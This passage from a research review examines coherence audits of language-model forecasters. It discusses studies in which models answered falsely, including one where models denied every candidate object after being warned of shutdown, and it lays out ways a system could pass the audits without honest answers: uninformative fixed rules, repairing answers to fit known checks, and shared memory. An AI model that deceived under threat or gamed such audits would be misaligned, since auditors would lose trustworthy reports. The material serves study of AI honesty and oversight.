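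An auditor might also use coherence to decide which of a single model's answers to trust. Potash tested this on 130 cases per model with known correct probabilities. Within every model, larger residuals (gaps between the direct answer and the one implied by the model's other answers) went with larger errors in the direct answer, with rank correlations from 0.40 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 0.62 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Gemini 3.8 Flash's direct answer was off by 0.41 on average when its two estimates agreed to within 0.1 in log-odds, and by 1.68 when they differed by more than 0.5.

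Part of this relationship is arithmetic. If two estimates of the same quantity differ by 0.5, at least one of them must be wrong by 0.25 or more. In general,

residual ≤ error of the direct answer + error of the implied answer

If the two errors are independent, normally distributed and equally large on average, the residual and the direct error will have a rank correlation of about 0.37, even if no case is harder than any other. The correlation will be lower if the estimates share some of their error, because the shared part cancels out of the residual. All seven observed correlations are above 0.37, so the residual probably carries some extra information, most likely because hard cases produce bigger errors in every answer.

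The residual doesn't show which of the two estimates is wrong. When they differed by more than 0.5, the implied answer was closer to the truth in 64% of cases for Gemini but only 28% for Haiku. Joy found the same problem with Jev and Laya. On one dataset, rebuilding each answer from broad categories and then narrower ones reduced Jev's accuracy by 22.9 percentage points and raised Laya's by 21.3. An auditor therefore can't resolve a contradiction by always preferring the direct answer or always the step-by-step one.

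Coherent answers also had sizable errors. Where the estimates agreed to within 0.1, the models' average errors ranged from 0.21 to 0.41, or about 5 to 10 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. Some of this error comes from cases that describe the evidence only in words such as "usually", which a model may reasonably translate into a different number.

### Changes of mind that are predictable

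Coherence also constrains how a forecaster's probabilities change over time. Someone who puts an event at 70% now, and expects to put it at 80% after thinking for an hour, should already say 80%. Under the rule behind the ExpEvidence check, a forecaster's current probability should equal the average of the probabilities it might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. A coherent forecaster can therefore expect its probability to change, but not to rise or fall on average.

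He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a test that requires no outcomes. They fitted a straight line to many changes of belief:

change in belief = M × starting belief + constant

The slope M is called the Martingale Score, after the mathematical term for a sequence whose expected next value equals its current value. M should be zero. If M is positive, the model tends to raise probabilities that were already high and lower those that were already low, which the researchers call belief entrenchment.

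They tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, on opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and on whether a conference would accept a research paper. With step-by-step reasoning, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, topic and instructions. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. A score of 0.103 means that if a model started ten points more confident in one opinion than in another, each step of reasoning widened the difference by about one point. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions, most scores were slightly negative, and none differed significantly from zero.

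On the forecasting questions, set-ups with Martingale Scores further from zero also had worse Brier scores. With step-by-step reasoning, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 corresponded to one slightly worse than 0.25. These were weak forecasters, so the result may not apply to good ones. He and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show this link for decisions about papers.

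A positive score also doesn't prove incoherence. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to events that happen 80% of the time and 40% to events that happen 20% of the time. As it considers good evidence, it will on average raise its probabilities for the first group and lower them for the second, so its score will be positive. But its answers could all follow from one probability distribution that is too cautious. The Martingale Score therefore reflects both incoherence and poor calibration. The Brier score penalises poor calibration directly, so we should expect some of the correlation between the two scores.

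The measurements of belief are also indirect. GPT-4o was instructed to judge as an independent observer, and it estimated a probability after every step of each model's reasoning. Its estimates correlated fairly well with those of two human readers (0.88 and 0.72), but a change in the score may partly reflect how GPT-4o responds to the reasoning.

### What could produce the correlation

The simplest explanation is that more capable models are both more coherent and more accurate. Paleka and colleagues accept that this accounts for part of their result. For comparison, they correlated their forecasters' Brier scores with error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The correlation was 0.55 for the questions from forecasting sites and 0.38 for the news questions. The combined coherence measures correlated more strongly with the Brier scores, at 0.62 to 0.85 for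 the forecasting-site questions and 0.49 to 0.66 for the news questions.

If general ability fully explained the link between coherence and accuracy, and MMLU measured that ability perfectly, coherence could not predict accuracy better than MMLU does. So the comparison is mildly encouraging. But with so few forecasters, the differences could easily be due to chance, and an exam imperfectly measures the abilities that forecasting requires.

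Incoherence also reduces accuracy directly, because contradictory answers can't all be right, but this effect seems to be small. When Yuan and colleagues moved GPT-5.1's forecasts to the nearest consistent set, the Brier score improved by only 2.8%. Incoherence therefore looks more like a symptom of poor forecasting than a major cause of it.

Leaked outcomes could also produce the correlation. Most studies use questions that have already resolved, and a model's training data may contain the answers. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) models a leak as pulling each forecast part of the way towards the true outcome. If it pulls a forecast halfway, the error halves and the Brier score, which squares the error, falls by three quarters.

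Leaked knowledge of outcomes also makes answers more coherent, because it pulls forecasts toward the true outcomes, which never contradict each other. Suppose a model gives 50% to a claim and 60% to its negation, and the claim is true. Moving both forecasts halfway to the truth changes them to 75% and 30%, so their sum falls from 110% to 105%, closer to the 100% that coherence requires. Models with more leaked knowledge will therefore look both more accurate and more coherent. This can't happen with questions about 2100, because their outcomes don't exist yet.

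Paleka and colleagues used only questions that resolved after their models' stated training cutoffs, which makes it less likely that the models had seen the answers. But Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that a model may know about events after its stated cutoff. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for GPT-4o. When a prompt told the model that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly dated a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents to 15 November, although it may have guessed. Andrews and Sarkar note that several of their models had cutoffs later than the stock dates, but they withheld the companies' names, which makes recall harder.

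Leakage is difficult to rule out afterwards. The usual test compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie gave five leading models only questions that resolved at least 30 days after their cutoffs, and four of the models still did better on the earlier of these questions. Models know more about the period just before their cutoff, so their forecasts get worse for questions further from that period. For the same reason, a model with a later cutoff can beat a more skilful one with an earlier cutoff.

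Paleka, Goel and colleagues, two of whom helped create the dataset of news questions, point out a further weakness in it. News reports mostly cover things that happened, so the wording of a question can give away its answer. On a similar dataset by other researchers, simple classifiers answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. A high score may therefore partly reflect skill at spotting cues in the wording.

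### Do the order-only checks predict accuracy as well?

The consequence check is the best available evidence here because it is the only practical check of the ten that needs ranks alone. Under the arbitrage metric, its correlations with the Brier score were 0.51 and 0.21, compared with averages of 0.50 and 0.25 for the seven checks that are equations. It therefore predicted accuracy about as well as a typical numerical check, but much worse than the two conditional checks.

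The "and" and "or" checks are both inequalities with an ordinal part (for "and", the upper limit), but "and" was among the better predictors of accuracy and "or" was among the worst. It is therefore hard to argue that ordinal content makes a check better or worse at predicting accuracy. Cond's advantage probably comes from its numerical part, because multiplying two probabilities correctly is much harder than ranking the product below both of them.

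Even this comparison is only approximate, because the researchers scored the consequence check by the size of each violation, which depends on the stated numbers. A purely ordinal audit would count reversals instead. It would also become less informative as models improve, because a check that every model passes can't be used to predict which is more accurate.

The Brier score may be an unfair measure of rankings, because a model that squares all its probabilities keeps its ranking but gets a worse score. To test whether coherent rankings are accurate, researchers could take pairs of questions in which one event happened and the other did not, and count how often the model gave the higher rank to the event that happened.

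### Coherent experts and coherent dogmatists

The same issue arises when combining the judgements of human experts. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* notes that even experts often rate "A and B" as more probable than A or B alone, and that averaging several people's forecasts does not necessarily remove the contradiction. Giving more weight to the people who contradict themselves least helps only if they also know more. Suppose an expert gives 70% to a true claim and 40% to its negation, while someone who knows nothing about the subject gives 50% to each. The expert is incoherent but has an average Brier score of 0.125, which is better than the coherent person's 0.25.

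The extreme case is Andrews and Sarkar's coherent dogmatist, who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%. In their test, this forecaster would give 100% to every event that includes the highest range of returns and 0% to every other event. With the frequencies assumed earlier, the forecaster's average Brier score would be about 0.50, more than twice that of the worst real model. Adding this forecaster to the 15 models would lower the rank correlation from 0.91 to 0.58.

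A forecaster who is dogmatic about one event can win a forecasting contest by luck. Paleka, Goel and colleagues describe a gambler who assumes that one party will win an election and answers every other question accordingly. Suppose the election is a toss-up, and each of 100 later events has a 90% chance if that party wins and a 10% chance if it loses. An honest forecaster says 50% for each event and scores 0.25 (lower is better). The gambler says 90% and expects to score 0.09 if the party wins and 0.73 if it loses. The gambler's average is much worse, at 0.41, but in half of contests the gambler easily beats the honest forecaster, with answers that are just as coherent. One test period isn't enough to distinguish this luck from skill, so the researchers recommend testing forecasters over several periods that don't depend on the same major event.

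The correlations show that dogmatists were rare among the models tested. They don't show that coherence excludes them.

A model that intends to mislead is a harder problem, because it can use the same abilities that produce a careful estimate to build a coherent misreport. None of these studies gave the models a reason to deceive anyone, so incoherence and inaccuracy were both mostly mistakes, and a model that made fewer mistakes of one kind tended to make fewer of the other.

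Such a lie would barely change a system's score on resolved questions. A system that believes an event has an 8% chance and reports 2% raises its expected Brier score by only 0.0036, less than a fifth of the gap between the best and worst models in the stock test. It could also answer honestly every question that will be scored and distort only the rest. And if general ability makes honest models both coherent and accurate, it will also make a dishonest model better at keeping its answers consistent. Among dishonest models, greater coherence might then reflect more skilful lying rather than more accurate answers.

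## Experiments with models that answer falsely on purpose

Some researchers have given language models a reason to answer falsely, or told them to, and then compared their answers. An auditor would most like to find contradictions between answers from separate sessions, where the model cannot see its other answers. Within a single conversation, a model can read its earlier false answer and repeat it. In separate sessions it has to decide each time what to say, so if it misreports only some answers, those may contradict its honest answers to related questions. A coherent misreport produces no contradictions, but real models may not misreport that carefully.

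### A guessing game split into identical copies

*Lying to Win* (Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues, 2026) adapts the game of 20 Questions. The model picks one object from a short list, such as apple, banana, orange and pear, and must keep to its choice. It answers a few yes-or-no questions that leave several objects possible. The researchers then copy the conversation once for each remaining object and ask about a different object in each copy ("Is your selected object the apple?"). An honest model says yes in exactly one copy. If the model says no in all of them, the researchers count the game as deceptive.

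A copy that denies the apple gives an ordinary answer, as does one that denies the pear. Only someone who compares the copies can tell that the denials contradict each other and that one of them is false.

The researchers ran one version of the game with no incentive, one with a rule that the model loses if it answers yes to such a question, and one with a warning that a losing model will be "immediately terminated and shut down". The table gives the share of games in which the model denied every object.

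| Model | No incentive | Losing rule | Shutdown warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 1.3% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0% | 0.3% | 42.0% |

Each figure covers 300 games, which use only ten lists, with the objects in every possible order, so the games are not independent tests. Of the 300, 120 use the same list of five planets. Under the shutdown warning, Qwen's rate ranged from 17% for vehicles to 83% for cutlery.

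The zeros in the "no incentive" column show that forgetting and random error did not produce the denials. The models also had little chance to forget, since they had to write down their chosen object in every reply. An auditor asking about the year 2100 has no such record of what the system privately thinks.

Models with no reason to lie produce the same pattern when they have no written record. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) asked four models to choose a secret word or to play a patient with a secret illness. After four turns, the researchers copied the conversation, asked for the secret in one copy, and asked about each of five candidates in the others. The models confirmed their own secret and nothing else in only 2% to 12% of word games and 2% to 26% of medical ones. Sometimes they confirmed several candidates or denied them all.

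The models failed because many chat systems delete a model's hidden reasoning after each turn. If the model chose its word in that reasoning, the choice is lost. The next answer then depends only on the visible conversation, which still fits several words, so nothing ties the model to one of them. When the researchers kept the hidden reasoning, the success rate in the word game rose to between 82% and 98%. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) had already described a model that makes up its object in 20 Questions only when the player asks what it is.

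A system can avoid contradicting itself without having had a fixed answer all along. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, studied a game in which the player guesses a secret five-digit number and the host scores each guess. ChatGPT's voice mode contradicted itself in all five games they played. They also simulated a host that had no secret number but whose answers always left at least one possible number. This host never contradicted itself, and players needed 5.92 guesses on average, the same as with an honest host. Another simulated host, which always chose the answer that left the most possible numbers, also never contradicted itself and raised the average to 8.37 guesses.

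Kocakir and Ugurdag's remedy is for the host to publish a coded fingerprint of the number before the first guess, so that the player can check the number against it at the end. A forecasting system could commit to a set of probabilities in the same way. That would prevent it from adjusting them later, but it could still commit to probabilities it doesn't believe.

The copied-conversation design can be adapted to probabilities. Suppose exactly one of three countries will be the first to land people on Mars. In separate sessions, the auditor asks whether each country is more likely to be first than a ticket is to win a lottery in which 30 of 100 tickets win. A model that answers no all three times is incoherent, because the three probabilities must add up to 100% but its answers imply a total of at most 90%.

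The auditor would still need a condition with no incentive, because models such as GPT-5.1 break this kind of rule without any pressure. Only an increase in violations under pressure would suggest distortion, but a threat might also make the answers less coherent by distracting the model, as the irrelevant remarks did in Andrews and Sarkar's test. A better comparison would replace the threat with an irrelevant sentence of the same length.

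False probabilities are also harder to detect than false denials because they can be much closer to the honest answer. Lowering a reported risk from 8% to 6% changes it by about as much as the average gap Potash found in Claude Opus 5.5's answers when the model had no reason to mislead anyone.

### Keeping to a false answer

Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2025), in *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*, told five models to mislead users and to keep their false claims consistent. The test used 600 trivia, translation and maths questions, and the researchers counted only those the model answered correctly without the instruction. After a false answer, they gave the model an unrelated task and then a follow-up question on the original topic.

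For the figures below, every model except o1-preview was given the instruction in its system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. For o1-preview, the instruction was in the user's first message.

| Model | False first answers | False again on follow-up | False again and consistent | Share of false first answers kept up consistently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 383 | 349 | 263 | 69% |
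| GPT-4o | 309 | 226 | 198 | 64% |
| o1-preview | 178 | 83 | 50 | 28% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 543 | 46 | 24 | 4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 463 | 34 | 16 | 3% |

The study reports consistency rates of 75% for o1 (263 of 349) and 88% for GPT-4o (198 of 226), counting only the cases in which the model answered falsely a second time. As a share of all false first answers, o1's rate is slightly higher than GPT-4o's because o1 abandoned fewer of them. Llama and Gemini readily gave false answers but dropped them more than 90% of the time, so asking again would usually have exposed them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet either refused the instruction or said that its answer was false.

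Each test took place within a single conversation, so the models could read their first answer before giving the second. The percentages therefore measure how well a model can stay consistent with a false answer it can see. Staying consistent across separate sessions could be harder. A model told to lie about the capital of Australia might say Sydney in one session and Melbourne in another. A difference between probabilities would be more ambiguous, because a system that says 2% in one session and 3% in another may be telling the same false story with a little noise or inventing a new number each time.

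Direct challenges are a poor way to get a model to abandon a lie. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) followed a model's lie with 14 questions such as "Are you lying?", each asked in a separate copy of the conversation. GPT-3.5 maintained the lie in more than 80% of its answers. Questions like these require no new facts, so the model can answer them by repeating itself.

Vaugrante and colleagues also trained models to give false answers on one subject and true ones on others, which is closer to a selective misreport. GPT-4o answered falsely 65% of the time on the chosen subject and 3% of the time elsewhere. For the smaller GPT-4o mini, the figures were 92% and 5%. The researchers left the consistency of these models' lies to future work. If a trained model lies about only one subject, the most promising questions are those that connect it to another.

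### Do deceptive answers change more easily?

Asking the same question again might also expose false answers, if they are less stable than honest ones. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models everyday dilemmas with an honest and a deceptive option. In one, a manager praises the user for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the mistake would cost the user a raise. The researchers reworded the dilemmas, sampled five separate lines of reasoning for each, and added random noise to the models' internal activations. In every test, deceptive recommendations switched to honest ones more often than the reverse.

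For repeated sampling, this result is a matter of arithmetic. If two runs of the same question are independent, "honest, then deceptive" is exactly as likely as "deceptive, then honest". It follows that

share of honest answers × their flip rate = share of deceptive answers × their flip rate

The models favoured honesty about 80% of the time when they answered without reasoning first. With an 80–20 split, the rarer kind of answer must flip four times as often as the other, so deceptive answers will look less stable even if the model has no special difficulty with deception.

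Some other evidence avoids this problem. The researchers took equal numbers of cases in which reasoning moved a model towards honesty and towards deception, and tracked which option the model favoured after each sentence. It favoured honesty for longer stretches than deception. They also blended the internal states behind pairs of answers from Gemma 3 12B, a small open model. The blend lost the answer at some point for 31 of 192 deceptive pairs and for none of the honest pairs. For Qwen3 4B, however, neither type of pair lost its answer unless the researchers added noise. Deception may therefore be somewhat fragile in some small models.

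In the dilemmas, the models recommended that someone else be dishonest, rather than misstating what they themselves took to be true. Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues chose this setup because it is easier to control, and acknowledge that it doesn't show what a model would do under stress.

An auditor of probabilities can still use repeated runs to tell which answers are stable, but not which are honest. If a system understates a danger in nine sessions out of ten, the honest answer is the rare one, so discarding unstable answers would remove it.

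### Why a contradiction is not yet a lie

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, by three researchers at Google DeepMind, argues that when a model contradicts itself across two sessions, it is often unclear which answer, if either, is its belief. With people and animals, we can look at what they do. Someone who says a bridge is safe but refuses to cross it reveals doubt about its safety. A chat model only produces text, so its actions are more statements of the same kind.

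The contradiction might be an error, a lie, or the result of a prompt that changed the model's belief or role. When the researchers told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They think the prompt may have changed Gemini's belief about which model it was, in which case Gemini was wrong but not lying. With prompts from the MASK honesty benchmark, by contrast, Gemini almost always dropped the assigned character when told that it could stop role-playing, which suggests that it had been writing fiction.

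A model may knowingly give a false answer without trying to deceive anyone. In another example, a user asked Gemma 3 27B a multiple-choice question about viruses, demanded a single letter, and said the correct answer would help make a biological weapon. The model often gave a wrong letter and then told the user it was trying to obstruct the project. If the model answered correctly elsewhere, a coherence audit would count this as a contradiction even though nobody was misled.

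Deceptive behaviour can also be a reflex. An opossum plays dead without any theory of what predators believe, and a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be responding just as automatically. To test whether a model is deceiving strategically, researchers have to change what the listener seems to know or what the model stands to gain, and see whether its answers change accordingly.

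*Lying to Win* varies what the model stands to gain, so it provides good evidence that the shutdown warning caused the false denials, but it doesn't show why. The model may have been protecting itself, or it may have taken the warning as a cue to play a character who would protect itself.

In *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) turn these doubts into a rule for testers. They call a claim an "honesty bug" only if the system is supposed to report faithfully and the claim conflicts with its own judgement at that moment. Contradictory answers to differently worded questions are only candidate bugs. If the tester has no evidence of the judgement behind a claim, the verdict is "inconclusive", since that judgement may have changed between answers. The researchers consider the original text of the model's reasoning the best evidence, although it can be incomplete.

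Their definition covers only claims that affirm or deny something, and explicitly excludes differences in confidence. A system that judged a disaster 30% likely but reported 3% would not have an honesty bug by this definition, yet this is the kind of misreport that matters for unscorable questions.

Role-playing is also a problem for methods that look inside the model. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and tested eight probes designed to detect lies from a model's internal states. Many failed, especially when they had to separate correct from incorrect answers by the same character.

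*Telling FIBS* (2026) takes a more practical approach by stating in advance what will count as a belief. One criterion for believing a statement is that the model predicts a set of training texts well, which it could do only if it had learned that the statement is true. This suggests a test for probabilities in which researchers train a model on invented records of a machine that breaks down on 8% of days, check that the model answers 8% when it has no incentive to lie, and then reward it for reassuring the user. They would know the honest answer and could measure how far the lie spreads to related questions. Checking the model's answer before introducing the reward is essential because *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* warns that training on invented information does not always produce the intended belief.

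### Questions that break a prepared story

Police interviewers face a similar problem when two suspects have agreed on an alibi. In *Outsmarting the Liars* (Vrij, Leal and colleagues, 2009), pairs of people either ate lunch together or pretended that they had. All the pairs prepared for an interview, and each person then answered alone. The interview included questions that were easy to anticipate, such as what they did in the restaurant, and questions that were harder to anticipate, such as where they sat in relation to the front door or how long the food took to arrive.

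Lying pairs agreed with each other as much as honest pairs did on the expected questions, but less on the unexpected ones, where the level of agreement identified liars and truth-tellers with 60% to 80% accuracy. Vernham, Granhag and Mac Giolla (2016), in *Detecting Deception within Small Groups*, explain that liars repeat what they have rehearsed, while honest people reconstruct an event from memory and so add and lose details. Honest groups are sometimes less consistent than lying ones on expected questions, so treating consistency as a sign of honesty can favour the liars.

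Unexpected questions can also be about central details. *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception* describes an experiment in which suspects faced a surprise second interview. The liars contradicted their first account more than the truth-tellers did, but questions about minor details were no better at revealing this than questions about central ones.

In *The detection of faked identity using unexpected questions and choice reaction times*, liars memorised a fake identity card, including a date of birth and an address. For the unexpected questions, they had to confirm or deny statements about facts that follow from these details, such as their star sign or postcode. Someone born on 20 April normally knows that their sign is Aries, but a person who has just learned the date has to work it out.

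The evidence for unexpected questions is mixed. In *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews* (Parkhouse and Ormerod, 2018), 60 students carried out a task around a university campus and another 60 pretended that they had. Unexpected questions did not raise the interviewers' accuracy above chance, but they did help people who later judged the transcripts, particularly when the questions were about places and times. *Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions* found no difference between liars and truth-tellers in how detailed or plausible their answers were. A meta-analysis estimated about 70% accuracy for a group of methods that includes unexpected questions, but *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* reports strong criticism of that figure, including that the most favourable results came from the least reliable data.

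An auditor of a language model is closer to the transcript readers than to the interviewers, and can compare thousands of answers by computer. But two sessions with the same model may invent the same answer about the restaurant table, even if neither had one prepared, because the same network produces both answers. Agreement between sessions is therefore weaker evidence of honesty than agreement between two suspects. A model can also work out the consequences of a false story much faster than a person under questioning.

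The questions about star signs and postcodes are probably the best guide for probabilities, because the story implies their answers without stating them. In the earlier example of a disaster and a treaty collapse, even the more careful lie raised the probability of a collapse if the disaster never happens from about 17% to 19%. A system that had prepared only its answers about the disaster's probability might still give the honest 17% and contradict itself. That difference of two percentage points would not change the order of the answers, so only a numerical check could find it.

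## How the checks can be passed without honest answers

A system can pass a coherence audit without being honest, and sometimes without knowing anything about the subject. It might give the same answer to every question, or its training might have made it coherent in general. An auditor needs different evidence to detect each case.

### Answers that carry no information

A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten checks that Paleka and colleagues use. It passes negation, paraphrase and ExpEvidence, and because its answers are all equal, it also passes the consequence, "and", "or" and AndOr checks. It fails the other three because But would require 50% to equal 50% + 50%, Cond would require 50% × 50% to equal 50%, and CondCond would require 50% × 50% × 50% to equal 50%. On the news questions, these three checks also had the highest correlations with accuracy under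 the arbitrage metric.

A slightly better rule passes all ten. The system treats every basic claim as an independent toss of a fair coin, so it gives 50% to A, 25% to "A and B", 75% to "A or B" and 50% to "B given A". The system can follow this rule in separate sessions without remembering its earlier answers. The rule fails when basic claims exclude each other. For example, three candidates for one office would each get a 50% chance of winning, for a total of 150%.

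A system can avoid revealing its beliefs in a rank audit by calling every pair of events "equally likely". If the auditor takes ties literally, a few questions are enough to expose this. If a, b and "a or b" are all equally likely, then a and b both have probability zero. The same argument applies to every other atom, but the probabilities of the atoms must add up to one. However, rounding also produces ties, so auditors have a good reason not to take them literally. If the auditor leaves ties out of the linear program and the system calls everything a tie, no constraints remain and every distribution fits. The auditor should therefore make the system choose which event is more likely, or at least report how many ties the system gave.

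A system that is forced to choose between events can still pass by following a simple rule. It puts the atoms in alphabetical order. To compare two events, it ignores the atoms they share and picks the event containing the last remaining atom. This gives the same ranking as assigning the atoms weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on in that order, because each weight is larger than all the earlier ones combined. The ranking therefore satisfies Scott's cancellation axiom and never ties two different events. An auditor can expose the rule by renaming the atoms or translating the questions, which would change the ranking, or by including comparisons with obvious answers.

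Resolved questions also expose empty answers, since a forecaster that always answers 50% gets a Brier score of exactly 0.25. But a system could answer those questions seriously and give empty answers only to questions that can't be scored. To test for this, the auditor can add a relevant fact to an unscorable question and see whether the answer moves in a sensible direction. A system that follows a fixed rule will ignore the fact.

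### Repairing answers to fit known checks

Paleka and colleagues built a tool called ArbitrageForecaster to find out whether they could improve a forecaster by making it more coherent. It answers a question in three steps:

1. Generate the other questions that a chosen check requires, such as the negation of the original question.
2. Put all of these questions to an ordinary forecaster.
3. Find the coherent probabilities to which a trader would move the answers to secure the largest guaranteed profit, and return the one for the original question.

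For negation and paraphrase, the last step averages two estimates in log-odds. For example, the trader moved a claim from 50% to about 45% because its negation had 60%, which implies 40% for the claim.

One round of repair doesn't guarantee coherence, because the tool repairs each answer using a different set of related questions. Suppose a question gets 50%, its paraphrase gets 60%, and a paraphrase of that paraphrase gets 70%. The tool changes the first answer to about 55%, using the 50% and the 60%, and the second to about 65%, using the 60% and the 70%, so they still disagree. The researchers therefore also applied the tool to its own output, up to four times. For the ExpEvidence check, they made up to four repairs in a row, each with a new piece of possible evidence.

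The table shows their results for GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, on the news questions. Each percentage is the share of question groups that failed under the arbitrage metric, and each repair column shows the result after four rounds.

| Check | No repair | Negation repair | Paraphrase repair | Both repairs | ExpEvidence repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 43% | 9% | 44% | 6% | 53% |
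| Paraphrase | 27% | 17% | 3% | 2% | 18% |
| ExpEvidence | 27% | 25% | 28% | 21% | 20% |
| Consequence | 10% | 3% | 2% | 0% | 6% |
| And | 20% | 65% | 12% | 39% | 5% |
| But | 75% | 91% | 79% | 97% | 68% |
| Cond | 88% | 96% | 95% | 98% | 87% |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.202 | 0.173 |

Each repair reduced failures on its own check but didn't reliably improve accuracy or results on other checks. Repairing negation more than tripled failures on the "and" check and made the Brier score worse. The paraphrase and ExpEvidence repairs improved the Brier score slightly.

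The negation repair may have worsened results on the "and" check by moving some answers much more than others. Suppose a model gives 15% to A and 85% to its negation, so the repair leaves A at 15%. The model gives 10% to "A and B" but only 60% to "not both", which implies 40% for "A and B". To fix this numerical inconsistency, the repair combines the two estimates into about 21%, which wrongly ranks "A and B" above A.

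This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less informative once someone optimises for it. Among unrepaired forecasters, less coherent forecasters tended to be less accurate. But after the negation repair, the forecaster was much more coherent on the negation check and less accurate. Paleka and colleagues warn that an AI system trained on such a measure could exploit it in the same way.

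Repair can also hide a selective misreport. Suppose a system reports 2% for a disaster but gives its honest 8% when someone words the question differently. One round of paraphrase repair averages the two in log-odds and returns about 4%. If the system gives this estimate for both wordings, the contradiction disappears, but the estimate is still about half the honest answer.

Averaging repeated answers is a weaker form of repair. Andrews and Sarkar note that the guaranteed profit against an average of several sets of answers can't be higher than the average guaranteed profit against the separate sets. In their test, averaging lowered this profit only modestly because the model usually gave the same answer each time.

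The simplest way to expose repaired answers is to use a check that the repairer didn't expect. The table suggests that this can work very well when someone has repaired only negation. It works less well against a system that repairs all its answers together, which is easiest when it can see all the questions.

### Seeing the questions together

Most of the incoherence that Andrews and Sarkar found in GPT-OSS-120B disappeared when they asked about all 14 events in one query. The average guaranteed profit fell from about 0.002 per dollar staked to roughly the level that rounding would produce. When a model is given all the questions together, it can choose probabilities for the four ranges of returns and add them up to get the other probabilities.

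Asking the model about an event and its complement in the same query reduced incoherence, but pairing events that merely overlapped, or that excluded each other without covering every possibility, increased it. So the improvement didn't come just from asking more than one question at once.

An auditor who asks related questions together learns mainly whether the model can construct a coherent set of numbers, and a deceptive model can construct a coherent false set just as easily. Answering the questions together is not dishonest, though, and someone who wants the best forecast should probably ask them all at once. Andrews and Sarkar used separate sessions because users of a deployed model ask their questions separately, with no shared context. For an auditor, separate sessions also prevent the model from fitting each answer to the earlier ones.

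Shared memory would undo this protection. The system might keep notes between conversations, retrieve its earlier answers, or have a prepared table of probabilities in its standing instructions. Four numbers would be enough for the stock-return test, since every answer is a sum of some of them. An auditor can look for shared memory by planting an unusual number in one session ("Analysts put this at 37.4%") and seeing whether it influences answers in another. The auditor can also ask the same questions both in one session and in separate sessions. If the answers are incoherent only in separate sessions, the system probably isn't sharing them.

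A system without memory could still work out the same distribution from scratch in each session. This seems to be difficult for current models. In one test, Andrews and Sarkar told the model to count how many past returns fell in each range, start from those proportions and then use its judgement. Strict counting would have produced coherent answers, but incoherence increased significantly. It decreased when the researchers supplied the counts and left out the procedure.

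Asking the questions in separate sessions therefore makes it harder, but not impossible, for a model to misreport its probabilities coherently. This protection will weaken as models get better at reconstructing the whole set of probabilities from a single question, an ability that developers should also want in an honest forecaster.

### Training for coherence

Developers can also train a model to be coherent. Andrews proposes using the best Dutch book as a penalty. Training then aims to increase

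usual reward − λ × guaranteed profit

where λ sets how much coherence counts and the linear program described earlier gives the profit. Andrews would also have the model answer several descriptions of the same problem and penalise any differences between them.

An unscorable question offers no reward for accuracy, so the only remaining pressure comes from the penalty. That penalty is zero for every probability distribution, including false ones, which is why Andrews recommends it as a supplement to other training signals.

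Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue more broadly for training language models on the relations between their answers, as well as on each answer separately. They also warn that a model may end up giving overly cautious answers that avoid contradiction but are useless, like the forecaster that always says 50%. They propose combining coherence training with rewards for being helpful and specific, or applying it afterwards while limiting how far the model can move from its earlier behaviour.

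Andrews cites some evidence that this kind of training works. In a 2023 study, Gregor Betz and Kyle Richardson improved the coherence of language models trained on artificial data by training them further on their own output. In a 2026 study, Kim and colleagues used a self-consistency penalty to reduce one form of incoherence in models, predictable changes in their probabilities.

Training on outcomes can improve coherence as a side effect. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* trained Qwen3-8B on about 54,000 forecasting questions, rewarding accuracy and good probabilities but not coherence. Arbitrage violations fell by 15% overall, as mentioned earlier, but violations by the frequentist metric fell by only 4%, and arbitrage violations on the negation check rose by 46%. Most of the training questions had a name or a place as the answer, and only about 2,000 were yes-or-no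 questions like those in the consistency checks, which may be why the training transferred poorly to negation.

A model that becomes more coherent after training only on outcomes has probably learned something about the events. The gain is less reassuring to an auditor if it comes from a coherence penalty, because the audit then measures how well the model learned the test.

### Does training change beliefs or only reports?

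A model that passes the checks after coherence training might have acquired coherent beliefs, or it might have learned to adjust incoherent ones before stating them. Its answers alone aren't enough to tell which happened, so some researchers have looked inside models.

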